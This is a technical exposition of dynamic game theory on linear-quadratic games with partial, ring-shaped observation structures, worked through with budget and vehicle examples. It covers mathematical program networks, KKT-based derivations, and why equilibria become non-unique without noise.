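When agent 2 cannot see $c$, agent 1 goes back to $a = 1$, even though agent 3 still sees $a$ and reacts to it. Agent 3's reaction matters to agent 1 only because agent 2 reacts to it. Influence passes one agent per step and stops at a missing link. In the complete ring, raising $a$ by 0.1 raises $c$ by 0.061, then $b$ by 0.049, and then agent 1's own closing move by 0.024.

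Lagrange multipliers put a price on each stage of that journey. Agent 1's opening problem, with every later rule as a constraint, has the Lagrangian

$$(a-1)^2 + (d-b)^2 + d^2 + \psi_c\Big(c - \frac{a}{1.64}\Big) + \psi_b\,(b - 0.8c) + \psi_d\Big(d - \frac{b}{2}\Big).$$

Setting the derivative in $d$ to zero gives $2(d-b) + 2d + \psi_d = 0$, and since $d = b/2$, $\psi_d = 0$. The derivative in $b$ then gives $\psi_b = -b = -0.436$, and the derivative in $c$ gives $\psi_c = 0.8\psi_b = -0.349$. The derivative in $a$ gives $2(a-1) = \psi_c/1.64 = -0.213$, so $a = 0.894$, as before.

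Agent 1's closing move $d$ responds to its opening move $a$, but this response contributes zero because agent 1 chooses both moves to minimise the same cost. A small shift in $d$ away from the optimum therefore leaves that cost unchanged to first order. Reactions by agents with other objectives do change it to first order, and the same pattern reappears in the general method.

### A network of optimisation problems

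Başar and Cruz (1981), in *Concepts and Methods in Multi-Person Coordination and Control*, describe structures like the ring as "partial closed-loop", meaning that each agent observes and remembers its own function of the state, which may differ between agents. For games without noise, however, they give conditions for a Nash equilibrium only in the open-loop and feedback cases. In March 2026, S K and colleagues attempted a general procedure for all the cases between those two.

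The method is based on a construction from *Mathematical Program Networks* (Laine, 2024). A mathematical program is an optimisation problem with a cost, constraints and variables that it controls. A network connects programs by arrows. An arrow from program $i$ to program $j$ makes $j$ a child of $i$, which means that $i$ takes $j$'s response into account when it optimises. Formally, program $i$ chooses its own variables and those of all its descendants, but only from combinations that solve the descendants' own programs.

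The solution graph $S^i$ makes "would accept" precise. Let $z$ be the list of all variables in the network, $z_{D}$ the part that belongs to program $i$ and its descendants, and $z_{-D}$ the rest. Then

$$S^i = \Big\{ z^* : z_D^* \text{ minimises } f^i(z_D, z_{-D}^*) \text{ over all } z_D \text{ with } (z_D, z_{-D}^*) \in C^i \text{ and } (z_D, z_{-D}^*) \in S^j \text{ for every child } j \Big\},$$

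where $f^i$ is the cost of program $i$, $C^i$ contains the points that satisfy its own constraints, and "minimises" means locally. An equilibrium is a point that belongs to every program's solution graph.

The one-lap game is a network of four programs, with arrows from $a$ to $c$, from $c$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $d$. The solution graph of the last program contains every combination of the four numbers in which $d = b/2$. The solution graph of agent 2's program contains only the combinations that also satisfy $b = 0.8c$, and agent 3's contains only those that satisfy $c = a/1.64$ as well. The solution graph of agent 1's opening program is a single point, the equilibrium. Backward induction therefore shrinks the set of candidates at each step until one remains.

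Laine restricts the theory to networks without loops, so the ring itself cannot be drawn as a network of three programs with three arrows in a circle. Laine's reason is that if programs 1 and 2 are each other's children, the definitions of $S^1$ and $S^2$ refer to each other. In the budget game with arrows in both directions, for example, we can declare that both solution graphs consist of the single point $u = 7$, $v = -3$. Each agent's program then has only one admissible point, which is therefore optimal, so the definition is satisfied. Any other pair of numbers would satisfy it equally well.

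S K and colleagues avoid the loop by unrolling the ring in time. They create one program $N_t^i$ for each agent $i$ and each step $t$, in which the agent minimises its remaining cost $J_t^i$ from step $t$ to the end. Every program has the dynamics from $t$ onward as constraints. Then they draw two sets of arrows:

- from $N_t^i$ to $N_{t+1}^i$, because an agent's action now affects its own next decision;
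- from $N_t^j$ to $N_{t+1}^i$ whenever agent $i$ observes agent $j$, because $i$ can then react to what $j$ did.

All arrows point forward in time, so the network has no loops even when the agents observe one another in a ring. With three agents and three steps, the network has nine programs, one for each agent at each step. The open-loop game has only six arrows, which link each agent's program to its own program at the next step. The feedback game adds twelve observation arrows to those six, and the ring game adds only six to them.

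The timing of the second rule matters if the observation pattern changes during the game. S K and colleagues draw the arrow when $i$ observes $j$ at step $t$. But agent $j$'s action at step $t$ first appears in the state at step $t+1$, and in their own notation agent $i$'s action at $t+1$ depends on what it can see at $t+1$. The arrow should therefore depend on whether $i$ observes $j$ at step $t+1$. If the ring stays the same throughout, the two conditions agree.

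### Three agents and three steps

Their worked example is an LQ game in which each agent moves only its own state, $x_{t+1}^i = A_t^i x_t^i + B_t^i u_t^i$, and has the cost introduced earlier for three vehicles, with a gap term for each of the other two. The observation pattern is the ring, so the rules have the form

$$u_t^1 = \gamma_t^1(x_t^1, x_t^2), \qquad u_t^2 = \gamma_t^2(x_t^2, x_t^3), \qquad u_t^3 = \gamma_t^3(x_t^3, x_t^1).$$

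The arrows out of $N_1^1$ show whose reactions belong in agent 1's first problem. Agent 3 watches agent 1, so it sees the result of agent 1's first action at step 2 and can react at steps 2 and 3. Agent 2 watches only agent 3, so it can't react until step 3, when it has seen agent 3's reaction. Agent 1's first problem includes agent 3's reactions at steps 2 and 3, but agent 2's reaction only at step 3. Agent 1 treats agent 2's action at step 2 as a fixed number, as an open-loop agent would.

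| Agent 1's problem at | Reactions of others, open-loop | Reactions of others, ring | Reactions of others, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | None | $u_2^3,\ u_3^3,\ u_3^2$ | $u_2^2,\ u_2^3,\ u_3^2,\ u_3^3$ |
| Step 2 | None | $u_3^3$ | $u_3^2,\ u_3^3$ |
| Step 3 | None | None | None |

In three steps, the influence cannot get all the way around the ring. Agent 2's reaction at step 3 changes its final position, which enters agent 1's final cost, but agent 1 would need a fourth step to react to that change, as it does with $d$ in the one-lap game.

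Each of these problems now becomes a Lagrangian. To keep the formulas short, write the dynamics and the rules as expressions that must equal zero:

$$e_k^j = x_k^j - A_{k-1}^j x_{k-1}^j - B_{k-1}^j u_{k-1}^j, \qquad h_k^j = u_k^j - \gamma_k^j(\text{what agent } j \text{ sees at step } k).$$

There are three kinds of multiplier. The multiplier $\eta_t^{j,k}$ is the price, in agent 1's problem at step $t$, of the dynamics that take vehicle $j$ to its position at step $k$. The multiplier $\lambda_t^{1,k}$ is the price of agent 1's own rule at the later step $k$, and $\lambda_t^{2,k}$ and $\lambda_t^{3,k}$ are the prices of the other agents' rules. Only these last prices depend on the observation pattern. Agent 1's three Lagrangians are

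$$\mathcal{L}_3 = J_3^1 + \sum_{j=1}^{3} \eta_3^{j,4\top} e_4^j,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = J_2^1 + \sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{k=3}^{4} \eta_2^{j,k\top} e_k^j + \lambda_2^{1,3\top} h_3^1 + \lambda_2^{3,3\top} h_3^3,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = J_1^1 + \sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{k=2}^{4} \eta_1^{j,k\top} e_k^j + \lambda_1^{1,2\top} h_2^1 + \lambda_1^{1,3\top} h_3^1 + \lambda_1^{3,2\top} h_2^3 + \lambda_1^{3,3\top} h_3^3 + \lambda_1^{2,3\top} h_3^2.$$

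The last three terms of $\mathcal{L}_1$ are the three reactions in the table. Changing the agent indices from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 gives agent 2's Lagrangian, and repeating the change gives agent 3's.

### Solving the conditions backward

The KKT conditions require the derivative of each Lagrangian to be zero in every variable that its problem contains. S K and colleagues first use them to remove the prices on an agent's own future rules. Take agent 1's last action, $u_3^1$, which appears in all three problems. Its conditions at steps 3 and 2 are

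$$2R_3^{11} u_3^1 - B_3^{1\top} \eta_3^{1,4} = 0, \qquad 2R_3^{11} u_3^1 - B_3^{1\top} \eta_2^{1,4} + \lambda_2^{1,3} = 0.$$

The multiplier on vehicle 1's final position is the same in both problems, because the condition for $x_4^1$ sets it equal to minus the derivative of the same final cost. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\lambda_2^{1,3} = 0$, as in the one-lap game. This result holds for every agent and every later step, provided the agent keeps the same objective throughout. An agent that expected its objective to change would have a reason to influence its later choices in advance.

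What remains can be solved from the end. (The subscript for the problem is dropped where it makes no difference.) At step 3, agent 1 balances effort against the final cost:

$$2R_3^{11} u_3^1 = B_3^{1\top} \eta^{1,4}, \qquad \eta^{1,4} = -\frac{\partial g_4^1}{\partial x_4^1}.$$

At step 2 the condition for the action looks the same, $2R_2^{11} u_2^1 = B_2^{1\top}\eta^{1,3}$, but the price now has a term for agent 3's reaction:

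$$\eta^{1,3} = -\frac{\partial g_3^1}{\partial x_3^1} + A_3^{1\top}\eta^{1,4} + \Big(\frac{\partial \gamma_3^3}{\partial x_3^1}\Big)^{\!\top} \lambda^{3,3}, \qquad \lambda^{3,3} = B_3^{3\top}\eta^{3,4}.$$

As in the budget game, the extra term is the slope of the other agent's rule times what the other agent's action is worth to agent 1. At step 1 there is one more such term for agent 3's reaction at step 2, with price $\lambda^{3,2} = B_2^{3\top}\eta_1^{3,3}$, and here the ring becomes visible in the algebra:

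$$\eta_1^{3,3} = -\frac{\partial g_3^1}{\partial x_3^3} + A_3^{3\top}\eta^{3,4} + \Big(\frac{\partial \gamma_3^3}{\partial x_3^3}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda^{3,3} + \Big(\frac{\partial \gamma_3^2}{\partial x_3^3}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda^{2,3}, \qquad \lambda^{2,3} = B_3^{2\top}\eta^{2,4}.$$

We can work backward from vehicle 2's final position, which matters to agent 1. Agent 2's last action therefore matters to agent 1 too. Agent 2 reacts to vehicle 3, which is part of the reason vehicle 3's position at step 3 matters to agent 1. Agent 3 reacts to vehicle 1, so vehicle 1's position at step 2 matters partly because it affects where vehicle 3 is at step 3. Agent 1 controls its vehicle's position at step 2 through its first action.

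The multiplier for vehicle 3's position at step 3 needs its subscript because the last term is missing from agent 1's problem at step 2, where agent 2's action at step 3 is a fixed number. This difference is harmless because agent 1's action at step 2 affects agent 3 only at step 3, too late to change vehicle 3's position at that step, so agent 1 doesn't need the multiplier in its problem at step 2. S K and colleagues observe that several multipliers are unnecessary in this way.

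In an LQ game, the agents' decision rules are linear up to constants, so their slopes are fixed matrices and the multipliers are linear in the states. Substituting one into the other should give backward recursions for the gains, which S K and colleagues call Riccati-like equations. Because the cost functions are convex and the constraints are linear, any solution of the KKT conditions minimizes each agent's cost.

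S K and colleagues give a derivation, but they do not write out the final recursions, solve an instance, or prove that a solution exists. Their game has no noise, and all agents know the observation pattern from the start. The pattern cannot depend on where the agents go, so the game excludes a driver who changes lanes to get a better view. They leave patterns that depend on the agents' movements, and games that are not linear-quadratic, to future work.

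Even a simple inequality constraint, such as a limit on braking, would complicate the algebra. Laine shows that with quadratic costs and linear inequality constraints, a solution graph is a union of polyhedral pieces instead of a single flat set, and each program has to optimise over the pieces from its children. An unrolled game also has as many levels as steps, and Laine cites a hardness result for chains of linear programs that optimise over one another's solutions. Solving a chain with $L+1$ levels is at least as hard as solving problems in the $L$-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly difficult classes of problem.

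### What agent 1 must assume about agent 3

The step from the KKT conditions to the recursions has a gap, which appears as soon as we try to write down agent 1's last rule. Let each position be a single number with $x_{t+1}^i = x_t^i + u_t^i$, set all weights to 1, and set the desired gaps to zero, since other gaps only add constants. At step 3 agent 1 minimises

$$(u_3^1)^2 + (x_4^1 - g)^2 + (x_4^1 - x_4^2)^2 + (x_4^1 - x_4^3)^2,$$

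and the condition for the best action is

$$4u_3^1 = g - 3x_3^1 + x_4^2 + x_4^3.$$

Agent 1 needs to know where vehicle 3 will end up but does not see it. Its rule is supposed to depend only on $x_3^1$ and $x_3^2$.

On the equilibrium path, agent 1 can compute where vehicle 3 is. But suppose agent 1 sees vehicle 2 exactly where predicted at step 2, then a metre ahead of its predicted position at step 3. Driver 2 may have accelerated too much, in which case vehicle 3 is where agent 1 expects it, since driver 3 watches only vehicle 1. Or vehicle 3 may have surged forward at step 1, and driver 2 saw this at step 2 and followed it. Then vehicle 3 is probably still too far ahead, and agent 1 should go a quarter of a metre farther for each extra metre in vehicle 3's final position. Agent 1 cannot tell these cases apart by remembering earlier observations, because vehicle 2's position at step 2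 is the same in both.

S K and colleagues give no rule for choosing between such explanations. The choice matters because agent 1 watches agent 2, so agent 2's best action at step 2 depends on the slope of agent 1's rule for step 3. If agent 1 always assumes that vehicle 3 is on its predicted path, it moves a quarter of a metre for every metre that vehicle 2 ends up farther ahead. If it assumes that vehicle 3 has shifted by the same amount as vehicle 2, it moves half a metre. In the second case agent 2 faces a reaction twice as strong, so it will generally choose a different action at step 2, even on the predicted path. A ring with an unseen state that matters can therefore have more than one equilibrium.

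The network does not fill this gap. Laine compares a mathematical program network to a game of perfect information, in which everyone who moves knows all earlier moves. The definition of a solution graph matches this comparison, because each program optimises with everything outside its control given. Applied literally to agent 2's last program, the definition gives a best action that depends on all three vehicles' positions, including vehicle 1's, which agent 2 cannot see. The arrows determine whose reactions an agent takes into account, but they do not restrict what those reactions may depend on. S K and colleagues impose that restriction separately, by writing $\gamma_3^2(x_3^2, x_3^3)$ in the Lagrangian, and the solution graph no longer determines this function.

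The simplest repair is a convention that every agent assumes whatever it cannot see is on the predicted path. This would make the gains definite, and it matches how the method already treats actions outside the arrows. But a driver who sees vehicle 2 surge would then always conclude that driver 2 acted alone, which is often wrong in a ring, because driver 2's only task is to follow vehicle 3. The one-lap game needs no convention, because the cost remaining when an agent moves depends only on the number it has seen and on what happens afterwards.

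### When everyone loses sight at once

In the occlusion games of Gupta and Fridovich-Keil, observation stops for all agents at once, just after they have all seen the same complete state. Until it resumes, no agent learns anything that the others do not, so none has to guess how an unseen agent responded to something only that agent could see.

The linear-quadratic version of the game is solved backward, one period at a time, using the feedback equations while the view is open and the open-loop equations while it is blocked. The final cost for each period comes from the start of the next one. As in ordinary feedback games, the computation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling that number makes it take about eight times as long.

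This handover is correct when a blocked period leads into an open one, because the matrix $Z$ from the feedback equations gives each agent's cost from the time everybody can see again, with all reactions included. When an open period leads into a blocked one, Gupta and Fridovich-Keil hand back the open-loop matrix $M$, which they describe as playing an analogous role. This is a problem because $M$ measures how an agent's cost changes with the state while the other agents' planned actions stay fixed. In this game those plans are not fixed, because the drivers make them after seeing where everyone is when the view closes.

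In the budget game, for example, suppose agent 1 chooses $u$ while the agents can observe each other, and observation ends just before agent 2 chooses $v$. Agent 2 knows $u$ and picks $v = u/2$, so agent 1's remaining cost is $u^2/4$ and its best choice is 0.8. The open-loop recursion holds $v$ fixed as $u$ varies, so it gives a marginal cost of zero, and agent 1 chooses 1. The correct remaining cost is the cost each agent will incur if all of them carry out the plans they would make from a given starting state. This cost is also quadratic in that state, so one more backward recursion would compute it.

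Gupta and Fridovich-Keil's experiments begin with the view blocked, so the first handover in each run is the sound one. The cars' paths determine when the view is blocked, so they recompute the blocked periods for each LQ game in their sequence of approximations. In the overtaking scenario, all 75 runs from random starting positions ended in a successful overtaking, after at most 170 rounds of approximation. The feedback solution to this game gave the most aggressive path, the open-loop solution the most cautious, and the alternating solution one in between. In a second scenario, two cars approach an intersection with a parked bus between them, and all 94 runs converged within 25 rounds. The driver with the lower penalty for changing speed learned to speed up and clear the intersection first.

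These results show that the procedure settles on sensible driving, but not that it finds an equilibrium. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil note that they have no proof of convergence. Each LQ game also treats the periods when a driver's view is blocked as fixed, so no driver in it can gain by moving to get a better view.

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) centers on looking for a better view. Its game sets an automated car trying to avoid a collision against a hidden road user trying to cause one. The hidden agent sees everything throughout, while the car sees only itself until the other comes into view, after which both see everything. Information is therefore one-sided at first, although S K and colleagues list this work among games in which all agents have the same information at each step.

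Zhang and Fisac also solve the later phase first. They compute the dangerous set, which contains the positions from which the hidden agent, once visible, could force a collision whatever the car did. In the earlier phase, the car commits to a path and the hidden agent replies with the path that is worst for the car. The car's path is safe if, at every point along it, the hidden agent could not have reached the dangerous set undetected. The car can edge sideways behind a truck to shrink the region where something might be hiding, and overtake once that region is small enough.

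Zhang and Fisac's car assumes the worst of all the positions consistent with what it has seen, which answers the question that the ring leaves open. That assumption is reasonable when the aim is to guarantee safety, but it does not carry over to a ring of agents whose interests conflict only in part. Driver 3 is not trying to harm driver 1, so the worst case would be a poor prediction of where vehicle 3 is. The strategic analysis also allows for only one hidden opponent at a time. It treats any others as obstacles, and the car must avoid everywhere they could be.

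### Some agents who see everything and some who see nothing

Başar (1975) studied a fixed mixture in which one group of agents sees the state $x_t$ at every step and a second group knows only the initial state $x_1$. He showed that the LQ game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the dynamics are subject to Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step and can move the state to any value. In that equilibrium, the first group's actions are linear in both $x_t$ and $x_1$, and the second group's are linear in $x_1$.

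An agent who sees the current state $x_2$ can still use the initial state $x_1$ to predict what its partner is about to do. Suppose two people steer the same car, and the one who can see chooses the last action $u$ to minimise $u^2 + (x_2 + u + v)^2$, where $v$ is the blind agent's action at the same step. The best choice is $u = -(x_2 + v)/2$. The blind agent planned $v$ at the start, as some multiple $kx_1$ of the initial state, so $u = -(x_2 + kx_1)/2$.

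Noise makes every state possible, so an agent with sight needs a sensible action for each state it might see. Without noise, it can use an arbitrary rule for states that never occur, and there are infinitely many equilibria. A 1977 paper extends the analysis to continuous time, with one agent of each type, and again finds a single equilibrium when there is noise. Başar points out that this equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because the blind agent cannot adjust its plan when something unexpected happens.

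The mixed structure is simpler than the ring because its information is nested. An agent with sight knows everything a blind agent knows, so it can compute the blind agent's actions exactly. In a ring, no agent's knowledge contains another's. Agent 1 sees vehicle 2, but agent 2's next action depends on vehicle 3, which agent 1 can't see. The same problem holds for every agent in the ring. Adding noise would let agent 1 weigh the two explanations for vehicle 2's surge by their probabilities. But agent 1 would then be estimating vehicle 3's position from the behaviour of agent 2, who is also estimating vehicle 1's position. Başar calls structures in which agents see only local parts of the state "extremely challenging" even in LQ games, and notes that an equilibrium strategy may need to track infinitely many quantities.

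## Why can one observation pattern support many equilibria?

Without noise, an agent in equilibrium sees only what it expected, and many rules give the same action for that one observation. These rules respond differently to deviations, so they can support different equilibrium paths. Game theorists call this informational nonuniqueness, and it arises even with two agents and no hidden state.

### One game, many slopes

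Take the budget game again, with costs $(u-1)^2 + v^2$ for agent 1 and $(v-u)^2 + v^2$ for agent 2, who sees $u$. Instead of the backward-induction rule $v = u/2$, let agent 2 use

$$v = \frac{u^*}{2} + s\,(u - u^*),$$

where $u^*$ is the move it expects and $s$ is a slope of its choice. When agent 1 does pick $u^*$, the rule gives $u^*/2$, which is agent 2's best reply, so agent 2 cannot gain by switching to another rule.

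Agent 1 minimises $(u-1)^2 + \big(u^*/2 + s(u-u^*)\big)^2$. At $u = u^*$ the derivative is $2(u^*-1) + s\,u^*$, which is zero when

$$u^* = \frac{2}{2+s}.$$

Agent 1's cost is an upward-curving parabola in $u$, so this is its best choice. Every slope above −2 therefore gives a Nash equilibrium. (Slopes below −2 do too, but with negative budgets.)

| Slope $s$ | $u^*$ | $v^*$ | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
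|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Agent 2 sees $u$ in every row. A slope of 0 reproduces the open-loop path, because an agent that ignores what it sees acts as if it saw nothing. A slope of 0.5 is the backward-induction rule. For any positive budget, there is a slope that makes it an equilibrium choice for agent 1.

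With $s = 2$ the rule is $v = 2u - 0.75$. If agent 1 moved from 0.5 to 0.8, agent 2 would reply with 0.85, and agent 1's cost would be 0.76. Agent 2's own cost would be about 0.73, compared with only 0.32 if it replied with 0.4, so it would not want to carry out this threat. The Nash condition permits the threat because it tests agent 2's rule only at the $u$ that agent 1 actually picks, where the threat does not raise agent 2's cost.

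The two first-order conditions contain three unknowns: $u$, $v$ and the slope of agent 2's rule. Agent 2's condition fixes the value of $v$, and agent 1's condition relates $u$ to the slope, but neither condition fixes the slope.

Steeper threats lower agent 2's equilibrium cost, which is $u^{*2}/2$. Agent 1 does best with $s = 0.5$, because $v = u/2$ in all these equilibria and $s = 0.5$ gives $u = 0.8$, the best value for agent 1 when $v = u/2$.

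### Başar's counterexample

In 1971, three publications claimed that LQ games have only equilibria in which strategies are linear in the state. Başar refuted this in 1974 with what he calls perhaps the simplest game of its kind. It fits two people who share the steering of a car that starts $x_0$ metres from the centre of its lane. In the first step, they steer simultaneously, agent 1 by $u_0$ and agent 2 by $v_0$. Agent 1 then sees the new offset $x_1$ and steers once more, by $u_1$:

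$$x_1 = x_0 + u_0 + v_0, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + u_1.$$

Agent 1 pays $x_2^2 + u_1^2 + u_0^2$ and agent 2 pays $x_2^2 + v_0^2 + \beta u_1^2$, where $\beta$ is zero or positive. The best last action for agent 1 is $-x_1/2$. Başar adds a term that is zero on the equilibrium path, where the offset is $\bar x_1$:

$$u_1 = -\frac{x_1}{2} + p\,(x_1^2 - \bar x_1^2).$$

The number $p$ plays the same part as $s$ in the budget game. If agent 2 steers too little and leaves $x_1$ larger than $\bar x_1$, agent 1 corrects less than it should, and both end up farther from the centre. With $\beta = 0$, the first-order conditions give $u_0 = -\bar x_1/2$ and $v_0 = -\bar x_1/4 - p\,\bar x_1^2$, and substituting these into the dynamics gives

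$$p\,\bar x_1^2 + \tfrac{7}{4}\,\bar x_1 = x_0.$$

The solution contains a square root of an expression in $x_0$ unless $p = 0$, so the strategies in the first step are not linear. For a car that starts 1 metre off centre, three values of $p$ give these equilibria:

| $p$ | Offset after the first step | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
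| 10 | 0.241 | 0.043 | 0.423 |

As $p$ grows, agent 2 does nearly all the steering and agent 1's cost goes to zero. Only $p = 0$ is subgame perfect. Başar's 1974 paper called the existence of so many equilibria "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results".

All equilibria in the family give the same path when $\beta = 1$. Agent 2's cost then contains $x_2^2 + u_1^2$, which agent 1 minimises at its last move. A small change in $u_1$ leaves that sum unchanged to first order, so how steeply agent 1 reacts does not affect agent 2's choice.

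Başar's 1977 continuous-time game, in which one agent sees and the other is blind, also has many equilibria when there is no noise. Even the equilibrium strategies that are linear in the current and initial offsets form an infinite family, again with a free parameter $p$. With $\beta = 0$, the blind agent's total correction is a third of the initial offset at $p = 0$ and 46% of it at $p = 1$.

He also calls the nonuniqueness "a blessing" in leader-follower games, in which one agent announces its rule first and is bound by it. The leader can choose whichever of the rules that agree on the path makes the follower behave as the leader wants. If agent 2 could commit itself in the budget game, it would announce a very steep slope and pay almost nothing.

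### Where the noise enters

Backward induction leaves only $s = 0.5$ in the budget game. Noise can have the same effect even if we require nothing more than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose agent 1's budget reaches the market as $x = u + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and agent 2 sees $x$ and pays $(v-x)^2 + v^2$. Now every $x$ can occur, so a threat that would be costly to carry out raises agent 2's average cost. Its rule has to be $v = x/2$. Agent 1's expected cost is then

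$$(u-1)^2 + \frac{u^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4},$$

which is lowest at $u = 0.8$ whatever $\sigma$ is.

Noise of this kind also gave Başar's mixed information structures a single equilibrium, and he proposed it as a general remedy in a 1976 paper. As the noise shrinks to zero, it selects one of the many equilibria of the game without noise. In LQ games with Gaussian noise, the equilibrium strategies do not depend on the size of the noise. Başar submitted the paper in August 1974, a month before Reinhard Selten submitted the work that introduced a similar device, small random mistakes, into general game theory.

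The noise has to affect the state, however. Suppose only agent 2's sensor is noisy, so that it sees $u + w$ but still aims to minimize $(v-u)^2 + v^2$. If agent 1 picks $u^*$ for certain, agent 2 knows this and attributes any other reading to sensor noise. Agent 2 therefore always plays $u^*/2$, the slope of its response to the reading is 0, and agent 1 picks 1. So a tiny disturbance to the budget selects the backward-induction path, while sensor noise selects the open-loop path, however small the noise is.

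Noise in the state still leaves many equilibria if agent 2 sees $u$ as well as $x$. Agent 2 can then use $v = x/2 + r(u - u^*)$ for any $r$ above −2.5. The second term is zero whenever agent 1 plays as expected, regardless of the noise, and agent 1's choice becomes $u^* = 2/(2.5 + r)$. This restores the whole family of equilibria, because agent 2 doesn't need its observation of $u$ and can use it to threaten agent 1.

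*Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions Under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations* (Sanjari, Basar and Yuksel, 2023) describes an earlier result of Başar's with the same pattern. In LQG games whose agents exchange their noisy observations one step late, certain conditions on the costs guarantee a single equilibrium, which is linear. If the agents also exchange their past actions, there are many equilibria even under those conditions. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) includes a game that has a continuum of equilibria for the same reason, since one agent sees the other's past action. The paper's version of backward induction picks out one of them.

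One response is to consider only strategies that ignore redundant information. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* justifies this for games in which everyone sees the state. In these games, an agent may be using past states only because the other agent does, and if both stopped, neither would have a reason to start again. This is a reason to choose the simpler equilibria, but the others are still Nash equilibria.

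### Who caused the surprise?

In a ring, even the requirement that every rule be the best one after every observation can leave several equilibria. In the one-lap game, no agent cared about an earlier move that it had not seen. Let agent 2 now want to match $a$, which it cannot see, and change agent 3's cost slightly too:

$$J^2 = (b-a)^2 + d^2, \qquad J^3 = (c-a)^2 + \frac{b^2}{4}, \qquad J^1 = (a-1)^2 + (d-b)^2 + d^2.$$

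The agents still move in the order $a$, $c$, $b$, $d$, and each still sees the move just before its own. The last move is again $d = b/2$, so agent 2 minimises $(b-\hat a)^2 + b^2/4$, where $\hat a$ is what it believes $a$ to be, and picks $b = 0.8\,\hat a$.

If $c$ is the number agent 2 expected, agent 2 also knows $a$. If it is any other number, either agent 1 or agent 3 has deviated, and agent 2 cannot tell which.

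Suppose agent 2 always blames agent 3. Then $\hat a$ and $b$ stay at their expected values whatever $c$ is. Since neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can influence $b$, agent 3 picks $c = a$ and agent 1 picks $a = 1$, so $c = 1$ and $b = 0.8$.

Suppose instead that agent 2 trusts agent 3 to follow a rule $c = ka$. It infers $\hat a = c/k$ and picks $b = 0.8\,c/k$. Agent 3 takes this reply into account and minimises

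$$(c-a)^2 + \frac{0.16}{k^2}\,c^2, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad c = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + 0.16}\,a.$$

Agent 2's trust is justified only if the fraction equals $k$, which requires $k^2 - k + 0.16 = 0$. The solutions are $k = 0.8$ and $k = 0.2$. In both cases $b = 0.8a$, so agent 1 minimises $(a-1)^2 + 0.32a^2$ and picks $a = 1/1.32 = 0.758$.

| Agent 2, when $c$ surprises it | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays |
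|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Infers $a = c/0.8$ | 0.758 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.242 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Infers $a = c/0.2$ | 0.758 | 0.152 | 0.606 | 0.242 | 0.115 | 0.459 |

Agents 1 and 2 do equally well under either inference, but agent 3's loss is four times as large in the last row. In that row, agent 2 takes a small $c$ as a sign of a much larger $a$, so each 0.1 that agent 3 adds to $c$ raises $b$ by 0.4. Agent 3 keeps $c$ far below $a$ to avoid raising $b$, but agent 2 accounts for this and is not misled.

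If we raise the weight on $b^2$ in agent 3's cost from 1/4 to 1, the condition becomes $k^2 - k + 0.64 = 0$, which has no real solution. Whatever $k$ agent 2 assumes, agent 3 wants to understate $a$ by more than that $k$ implies. Such a rule exists only for weights up to about 0.39, but the equilibrium in which agent 2 blames agent 3 exists for every weight.

Agent 2 can also divide the blame. If it attributes a share $\varphi$ of every surprise to agent 1 and the rest to agent 3, agent 1 picks

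$$a = \frac{1}{1 + 0.32\,\varphi},$$

which runs from 1 when $\varphi = 0$ to 0.758 when $\varphi = 1$. An even split gives 0.862. None of these equilibria contains a threat of the kind that backward induction removes, because every agent's action is the best one given what it believes.

In the ring, the equilibrium that small noise selects depends on the relative size of the agents' errors, even as those errors approach zero. Suppose agents 1 and 3 make Gaussian errors of equal size in carrying out their moves. Agent 2's best estimate then attributes 48% of a surprise to agent 1, and agent 1 aims for $a = 0.867$ no matter how small the errors are. If agent 3's errors are much larger than agent 1's, $a$ is close to 1. In the budget game, by contrast, the size of the noise made no difference.

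A complete description of a ring game must therefore include what each agent believes after a surprise, or a model of errors from which those beliefs follow. S K and colleagues specify neither. Sequential equilibrium, the standard tool in game theory for supplying beliefs, derives them from small perturbations of the strategies. Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that it imposes a single, arbitrary system of beliefs on everyone. His alternative drops that requirement and replaces the perturbations with a simpler consistency condition, which also covers games with a continuum of actions, such as the game of S K and colleagues.

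### What happens when agents see more

The table of slopes includes the open-loop path even though agent 2 can see. This is an instance of a general theorem by Dubey and Shubik (1977), in *Information Conditions, Communication and General Equilibrium*. They compare two games with the same moves and payoffs, but agents in one game can make finer distinctions about what has happened. If nothing is random and agents do not randomise, every equilibrium of the game with less information is also an equilibrium of the game with more.

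To prove that an equilibrium survives when agents observe more, we let every agent keep its old strategy and ignore the new information. Suppose some agent could gain by using that information to deviate. The others still follow their old strategies, so the deviation leads to one definite sequence of moves. The agent could have made the same moves in the less informed game and gained there too, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The argument also assumes that no sequence of moves brings an agent twice to situations it cannot tell apart in the old game. Otherwise the old game might not have let it act differently the second time.

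The theorem fails for randomised strategies. In matching pennies, one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If the second agent can see the first one's coin before choosing, it wins every time and has no reason to keep randomising.

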